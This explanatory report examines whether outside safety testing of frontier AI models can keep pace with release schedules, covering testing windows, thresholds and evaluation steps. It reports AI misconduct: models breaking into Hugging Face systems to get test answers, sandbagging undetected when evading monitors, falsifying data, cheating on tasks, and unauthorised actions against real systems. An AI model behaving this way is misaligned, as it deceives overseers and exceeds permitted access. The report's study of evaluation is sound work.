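# Can safety testing of frontier AI models keep pace with their release?

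## What is pre-deployment evaluation, and what would it mean to keep pace?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable when they come out. Developers do most of the testing themselves. They also give outside testers, including government bodies in Britain and the United States, access to some unreleased models, often for no more than a few days. Careful testing takes time and developers replace their models quickly, so a thorough tester can finish only after the model is public or a newer one has replaced it.

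### What the tests look for

Developers largely agree on which abilities to worry about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. METR, a nonprofit that also tests models itself, found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research belongs with the weapons because, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains, a sharp acceleration of AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly. (Anthropic is the developer of the Claude models.)

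*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges danger by what a model adds to the tools a particular person or group already has, so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. The answer can depend heavily on the test. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants had to do the work in a laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed it.

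That gap between knowing and doing explains why developers use several kinds of capability test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, describes them as a rough sequence:

- A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days.
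- A *bottleneck assessment* checks for a specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. For a model near the danger level this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and more if something worrying turns up.
- A *threat simulation* has people or models attempt a long stretch of a realistic attack, with and without the model's help, using harmless stand-ins. The Forum regards this as the most direct measure of risk, but so costly that it may not be feasible for every model.

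All of these depend on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools and further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who does this badly will conclude that the model lacks abilities it has.

Harmful tendencies are separate from dangerous capabilities, since an obedient model can help a criminal and a disobedient one may be too weak to do damage. Both problems appeared together in July 2026, when models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI then tested for this behavior by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and that its successor,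 GPT-6 Astra, never did. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, reports that the model, when pushed to evade the monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected.

Testers also check the safeguards meant to stop people from using a dangerous ability. They attack them with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, have to catch the requests the model doesn't refuse.

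### Who does the testing

The developer tests a model first, because it has the model first. The best-known private outside testers are METR and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models. The government testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a briefing, the Royal Australian Air Force describes CAISI's role as testing major firms' frontier models for cybersecurity and national security risks before public release. The trade news site Forkast names UK AISI and Apollo Research as testers of Astra.

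A few days with the ordinary product would not be enough for outside testers. An older forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, argues that developers should give them at least a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, with the surrounding filters turned off. Otherwise, testers who are trying to measure the model's abilities end up measuring its safeguards.

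Anthropic has also begun asking outsiders to review its reasoning. It writes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its models together, and in some circumstances asks an independent reviewer to comment publicly on a report within 30 days. This review can expose a bad argument, but it doesn't replace giving outsiders time to test the model.

### How a result is supposed to affect release

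Developers use capability thresholds to decide how to act on test results. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have them. A developer can release a model that stays below the threshold with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must strengthen the protections before releasing it.

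OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Critical means that it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must also cover development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

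Astra was the first model to reach that level, and its last month before release shows how the process works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training, begun after the Hugging Face break-in, and said the company would revise the framework. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it on 3 September.

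OpenAI could still release the model after it crossed the threshold, but it had to satisfy itself that the safeguards were sufficient. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The evaluation changed what the company did and caused some delay, but the company also wrote the threshold and made the final decision.

Other thresholds are much harder to test against. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at double its previous pace, with automation a plausible cause. A week of benchmarks seems unlikely to settle whether the pace has doubled. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that confidently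 ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about how it would respond to a bad result. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to follow alone. It argues that if one company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This change limits what faster evaluation could achieve, because a timely warning helps only if someone will act on it.

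### What keeping pace could mean

People who say that testing cannot keep up with AI may mean any of several things. The simplest is that testing does not finish before release, so users get the model before the evidence is available.

A test can also finish on time but later stop describing the model in use. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's system card, the document that sets out its safety tests, on 22 September to add results from updated alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Nothing suggests that the original tests were wrong, but less than four weeks after release the same model was being used in a different way, which created new ways for it to go wrong. CSIS recommends reassessment after material changes in performance for this sort of reason. The extreme case is when a new model replaces the one tested, which has a precedent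 in computer security. Evaluators working under the Orange Book, an American standard of the 1980s, often certified products that their makers had already replaced.

A model's abilities can shift even when its developer changes nothing, because people learn to get more out of it. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic therefore treated six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation as grounds for a new assessment. The company had first set the interval at three months, but it missed that deadline by three days, found that the extra time had produced better evaluations, and doubled the interval to avoid rushed work. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so a modest upgrade might be released and replaced between two reports.

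Finally, the test itself may be out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the chance that the problems or their answers had appeared in the model's training data. It built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. Running ExploitBench faster would not have helped, because OpenAI needed a harder test.

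### Speed and capacity

How long one evaluation takes is a different thing from how many evaluations a system can finish in a year. A formula from the study of queues makes the relation exact. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives it as

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time each item spends there. The items can be shoppers in a supermarket, or models under evaluation.

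If N items pass through a system during a period T that begins and ends with the system empty, and they spend a total time A inside, then the average number present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T, and the average stay is A/N. The law follows because A/T = (N/T) × (A/N). As Little explains, an item that is present is also accumulating waiting time, so the same total gives both averages. Arrivals need not be regular, and the order of service does not matter.

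Suppose developers together produce two new models a month and each evaluation takes three months. Then an average of 2 × 3 = 6 models are under evaluation at any time. If each team handles one model at a time and new models arrive steadily, six teams are enough to evaluate all 24 models in a year. No backlog builds up, but each report still arrives three months after its evaluation began.

Hiring six more teams would not change that, because extra teams can shorten an evaluation only if they can divide up the work on a single model. They can remove a backlog, though. Four teams could finish only 16 evaluations a year, so the backlog would grow by eight models a year, and each new model would wait longer than the one before.

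### Before release or after it

Now take a single developer that replaces its model every R days, and an evaluation that takes E days. If the evaluation begins on release day, users spend the first E days without its result. The result is available for the remaining R − E days, which is a fraction

1 − E/R

of the model's life. With E = 30 and R = 60 the fraction is one half. If E is equal to R or longer, the fraction is zero, and every report describes a model that the developer has already replaced.

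The developer can instead finish the same evaluation before release. The result then covers all 60 days, but this delays the release by 30 days.

| Evaluation (E) | Replacement interval (R) | Average number under evaluation (E/R) | Share of life covered if testing starts at release | Delay if testing finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 60 days | 0.25 | 75% | 15 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 0.5 | 50% | 30 days |
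| 30 days | 40 days | 0.75 | 25% | 30 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 1.5 | 0% | 90 days |

The middle column applies Little's law again, with one model arriving every R days. In the 30-and-60 case, a single team is idle half the time, yet its findings are still unavailable for half of the model's life. In the bottom row, two teams can evaluate every model, but they never report on one before it is replaced.

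A 30-day delay does not necessarily mean fewer models. If the developer keeps building the next model during the evaluation, releases still come every 60 days, and users get each model 30 days later than they otherwise would. If work on the next model has to wait for the result, the cycle lengthens to 90 days. A developer can also delay release for only part of the evaluation. If it holds a model for the first 10 days of a 30-day evaluation, the report comes 20 days after release and is available for two thirds of the model's 60-day life. Evaluation can also start before the model is finished, since developers can test saved versions from earlier in training.

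These fractions can mislead because they weight every day equally, regardless of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer can gather safety evidence during a deployment it can modify quickly, but that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. If a model's flaw lets someone cause sudden, severe harm in the first week, a report on day 30 is too late, however much of the model's life is left. A report is also too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

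## How often are models released, and how long do outside testers get?

Since August 2025, OpenAI has released a new version of its main model about every eight weeks, and Anthropic about every nine or ten. Publicly reported periods of outside testing before release have ranged from three days to a little over a month, and about a week is common. A week is about an eighth of OpenAI's release interval, so testers could have several times as long and still finish before the next model came out, though each model would then reach users later. Google DeepMind's pace in autumn 2026 leaves much less time for testing between releases.

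### How quickly one model follows another

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to Michael Chen (miclchen) in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. GPT-6 Astra followed 392 days later, on 3 September 2026. In between, OpenAI released versions 5.1 to 5.6, so the seven steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averaged 56 days. The steps were uneven, and at least one of the releases, GPT-5.3-Codex, was a specialised coding model. The most recent gaps are a little longer than the average. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra about two months after the last update to GPT-5.6. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came at most 75 days later, since the research group Epoch AI (2026) had tested it for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November.

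Anthropic's releases are harder to count because it runs several lines of models at once. Its strongest models now come in pairs. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos goes only to vetted partners. Their predecessor, Mythos Preview, had been in strictly limited distribution since early April 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The 5.1 versions followed on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), 337 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5. If we count Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as the releases after Sonnet 4.5, the average gap is 67 days.

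That count understates the difficulty for testers. Anthropic also published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* shows Opus 5.5 outscoring Fable 5.1 on almost every benchmark with scores for both. Opus is nominally a different line, so it did not replace Fable. But someone who spent all of September evaluating Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's best public model would have been testing its second best by the end of the month.

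Google DeepMind released models even faster. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) counts Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The three gaps between those releases averaged no more than about 16 days. Some of these models may serve different purposes, as the Opus and Fable lines do, but at least one was a direct advance on another. In October, the same firm scored Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

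| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | about 100 |
| | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | between November 2025 and April 2026 | |
| | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | |
| | GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, to selected organisations | about 65 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 69 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | by 17 November 2026 | 75 at most |
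| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | early April 2026, to selected organisations | about 60 |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | about 65 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | by 17 November 2026 | 77 at most |
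| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | by 28 October 2026, to selected users | |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | about 21 |

Developers also change models without giving them a new number. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and published new safety results for the update. But not every release needs a complete evaluation. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company skipped its most demanding biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones.

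### How long outside testers have had

Chen collected the testing times that developers and testers had made public up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Chen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list is more a guide to the original documents than an authority. Its testing time for GPT-5, the longest among recent models, matches the account of the tester, METR, which reports receiving access four weeks before release.

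OpenAI's system cards describe two later cases. Four private firms began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month, while Apollo Research had three days with Astra.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | Chen |
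| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Chen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | four weeks of access, three of work | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | a week or less | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Chen |
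| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | one week | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week | Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | four private firms | more than a month, partly during limited release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

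METR had a comparatively long window to test GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint, a saved version of the model, on 10 July 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, after about three weeks of testing, which left OpenAI six days to respond. Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks on GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, but Chen does not count that as independent testing because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

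For GPT-5.6, the length of the testing window depends on whether one counts to the limited release or the general launch. The four firms had been testing for 23 days when OpenAI released the model to a first group of trusted organisations on 26 June. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during that preview, and it says it had dealt with all the firms' findings before the general launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured the model's capabilities before the limited release and tested its biological safeguards afterwards, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The preview gave testers more time, but it also let a small number of customers use the model before the results were available.

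Astra is the more surprising case because OpenAI held it back specifically to do more safety testing, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra almost four weeks after warning that it might have Critical cyber ability, yet Apollo had only three days to test it. UK AISI reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis and that it could not complete its agentic tests of how easily Astra can be monitored. Apollo may have had so little time partly because it tested a near-final version, which OpenAI could not have handed over until training was almost done. Even so, a delay for safety does not automatically give outside testers more time, because the developer decides who gets the extra days.

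### Days of access and days of work

Chen warns that testers who receive a model seven days before launch won't necessarily have seven days to evaluate it. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for one week, which included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming (trying to break the model's protections). UK AISI got Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release, and Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

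How much a tester can do in a day also varies, because the developer limits the number of requests testers can send to the model. In July 2026, testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they often had to share a single connection, and its request limit, with other testing organisations. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large evaluations before release, however many days they are given.

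Apollo, by contrast, could send Astra requests in bulk for two of its three days of testing. In one simulated research task, it managed 10,000 ordinary runs and another 20,000 as a control. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs, a rate of 0.17%, which is fairly precise given that many runs. Apollo still did not think Astra's low rates of misbehavior were substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of all samples included a remark that Astra might be in a test, and Apollo had too little time to investigate this. More requests per hour would not have helped, because Apollo needed time to design and build better experiments.

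Outside testers do not always get the model that is released. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that testing checkpoints instead of the finished model was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were almost identical to the final versions. That may well be true of a late checkpoint, but outsiders have no easy way to confirm it. Practice seems to have improved somewhat. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its published results on one that OpenAI had identified as representative of the version it meant to launch, though this still meant relying on OpenAI's word.

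Testers therefore have to choose between starting early, with more time but a model that may still change, and waiting for the final version, with very few days to test it. A longer window only partly removes this trade-off.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 was at the short end of the range. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. That allowed at most 12 days for testing, but Apollo has indicated that it had less. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and released the model on schedule.

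Apollo behaved as a careful tester should. It declined to give a conclusion it could not support, and Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, so readers would know not to take Apollo's involvement as reassurance. But Apollo's decision had no visible effect on the release. If the release had required Apollo's approval, the lack of testing time would have meant a delay, but Anthropic instead released Opus 4.6 with one fewer outside opinion.

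Counting testing windows also has a weakness. A count of the outside organisations with access to Opus 4.6 would include Apollo alongside UK AISI and CAISI, although Apollo delivered no verdict. Seven months later, Apollo did deliver results on Astra, in three days, but warned that they proved little. The two outcomes therefore differ less than they appear to as evidence of whether either model was aligned.

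### Access depends on goodwill

Testers can do little about short testing windows because most have no right to access at all. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributes the short windows and limited connections to this dependence. Testers who push too hard for better terms, or complain too loudly about the current ones, risk being denied access next time.

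This is one former insider's view, and there is some evidence against its bleakest version. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included unwelcome remarks from testers in their system cards, including Apollo's doubts about Astra and its refusal to assess Opus 4.6. Developers evidently tolerate some criticism, but outsiders can't see how much the testers hold back.

Outside testers can lose access from one model to the next, as a case from September 2026 shows. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. UK AISI had been able to test the previous model, Mythos 5. A year before the refusal, Anthropic had described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development and to non-public configurations, and had changed its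 defenses in response to their findings.

Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations at the time, but that alone doesn't explain the decision. As Ticong points out, Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way, and UK AISI could still test that model. A few weeks before the 5.1 release, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real systems during the institute's cyber tests. No public evidence shows that this report influenced Anthropic, and the Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI and Anthropic continue to work closely together.

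Mythos 5.1 did get some outside testing, because METR tested Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. But UK AISI would probably have looked for different risks. The institute has particular experience of attacking safeguards and testing cyber abilities, and Mythos permits work in those areas that Fable blocks. When access is voluntary, a developer can choose its testers, and so partly choose which dangers outsiders will look for.

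### Have the windows become shorter?

The best-known evidence that testing time has shrunk is a Financial Times report from April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 and only days with o3. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run some of its promised misuse tests only on older and weaker models. In these tests, specialists give a model extra training on dangerous material. Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

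The fall from six months to days is real, but the two figures describe different kinds of testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to explore GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and has not stated how long each of them could use the model. They were looking for any kind of problem in a system unlike anything they had used before. The later, shorter testing periods are mostly for specialist organisations that have already built their tests. METR also had more than a few days with o3, working on it and o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own.

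The fairest way to compare testing times since 2024 is to look at the same tester and the same developer. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, two to three weeks for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's record with Anthropic looks worse. The institute had a week or less at first, then eight days, then three working days, and later no time before the release of Mythos 5.1. By contrast, firms spent a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards, but they were looking for jailbreaks rather than measuring how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards.

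Published testing windows vary widely and show no steady decline after 2024. Their length seems to depend more on who the tester is, what it is testing for and how rushed the developer is than on the date. This evidence is limited because Chen could include only tests with a published duration, and many have none. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They may be describing windows that were never made public, in which case the published record overstates how much time testers get.

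Even without a decline, the windows are short by the standard of the European Union's later code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days, or about four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. METR's access to GPT-5 just reached that length. Four weeks is half of OpenAI's average release interval and less than half of the time between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind released Neon three weeks after Carbon topped the rankings, so a four-week evaluation that started the day Carbon reached the top would have had a week left when Neon came out.

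## Which parts of an evaluation take the time?

Running the tests is often the quick part of an evaluation. METR's standard measurement of a model involves about 1,000 attempts at software tasks, which in theory take about a day. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to learn how the model behaves, fix what breaks and check the results. Testers can do some of their work before they receive a model, and more staff or computing power would shorten other parts. A few parts have a minimum length whatever the budget, such as a laboratory trial with novices, which can take months.

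### Three weeks with GPT-5

According to Chen's timeline, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the model's release.

METR measured GPT-5's *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve that estimates the probability of success for each task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 this was about 2 hours 17 minutes, although models usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

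METR describes its usual procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Staff connect to the model and find out how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they also have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behavior in the developer's interface.
2. They do the elicitation on a small set of practice tasks. This means choosing a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and correcting failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
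3. They launch six runs of every task in a separate, larger set. They often have to restart runs because the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.
4. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and staff look for more by hand. Several reviewers then decide how to score the flagged runs.

This procedure takes one to two weeks, so it would have filled between a third and two thirds of the three weeks METR spent on GPT-5. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that this was unlikely. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says greater access and better methods made this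 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

Faster computers would have made little difference. If the runs take one day of a one- to two-week procedure, even instant runs would shorten the procedure by only 7% to 14%.

Experience with an earlier model saves more time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it had preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. METR had already concluded that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to bring the dangers it was looking for, so it mainly had to establish that the new model was a small advance. This shortcut requires evaluators to know that the developer has made no important change to the model's design or training, which outsiders can hardly check without the developer's help.

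A complete evaluation has more steps than METR's measurement, and they differ in what would speed them up.

| Step | Can testers prepare it? | Would more staff or computing power help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats | Almost entirely | A little |
| Building tasks | Yes, until models outgrow them | Yes |
| Elicitation | Only the tools | Partly |
| Running agent tasks | Only the software | Yes, but no faster than the longest single run |
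| Trials with human participants | Design and recruitment | It makes the result firmer, not faster |
| Expert red-teaming | Recruitment and a plan of attack | Yes, if experts can divide the work |
| Testing safeguards | A collection of known attacks | Yes, once the safeguards exist |
| Reading transcripts | Only the scoring rules | Yes |
| Writing up | A template | A little |
| Fixing and retesting | No | It shortens each round, but the rounds still come one after another |

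### Work that testers can do in advance

Testers can choose which threats to test for before they have access to the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers start from a broad danger, such as biological weapons, and work with specialists to turn it into detailed scenarios, which then guide the tests. They can reuse the scenarios for the next model unless it has a new kind of ability. If a model learns to operate a computer, for instance, specialists have to judge whether that removes an obstacle an attacker used to face.

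Building the tasks is slower. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the removed or revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 2.3 hours to 3.6, an increase of 55%. Some of that increase is random variation between runs, but a tester with a poorly chosen set of tasks can evidently misjudge a model by a wide margin.

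METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each attempt at a task of eight hours or more takes at least about a working day, and a failed attempt adds nothing to the average. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of that length and relies on estimates for the rest.

Hard cybersecurity tests are also expensive because of the software flaws they use. A model may have seen published flaws in its training data, so the best test uses zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark built on serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000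 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once someone published it.

Testers also need a secure place to run these tasks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. UK AISI, which had its own incident during a cyber test, reported in October 2026 that it had changed its evaluation security and still had work to do. It can reuse a secure environment for later models, but each stronger model may find a new way to escape.

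### Work that more people or computing power would shorten

Most elicitation has to wait until testers have the model. They can prepare several scaffolds in advance, but they still have to find out which one suits the model. The choice affects the result. For example, UK AISI acknowledges that the simple scaffold it uses for short cyber tasks understates what models can do. More staff can try more approaches at once, but it is not obvious when to stop, because a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody has yet found the right way to elicit it.

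Longer runs also reveal more ability. UK AISI found that in cyber tests a model's success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it may use. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) In symbols,

success rate ≈ a + b log₂(T)

where T is the token budget and a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds the same amount, b. If b is 5 percentage points, raising the success rate by 20 points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. The relation cannot hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, but UK AISI saw no sign of levelling off in simulated attacks on computer networks. There, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

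Tests with a small token budget can miss some of a model's abilities. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only when models used more than 10 million tokens. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

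Someone then has to check what the model did in those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
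| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. With more reviewers, METR would have finished reading the transcripts sooner, but someone would still have had to decide whether a dishonest success should count as evidence of ability.

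Testers have to examine safeguards separately from abilities, which adds work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge, answering 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have made them look equally dangerous. The two kinds of test can run side by side if the developer supplies one version without safeguards and another with them, but the safeguard test has to wait until the safeguards are finished.

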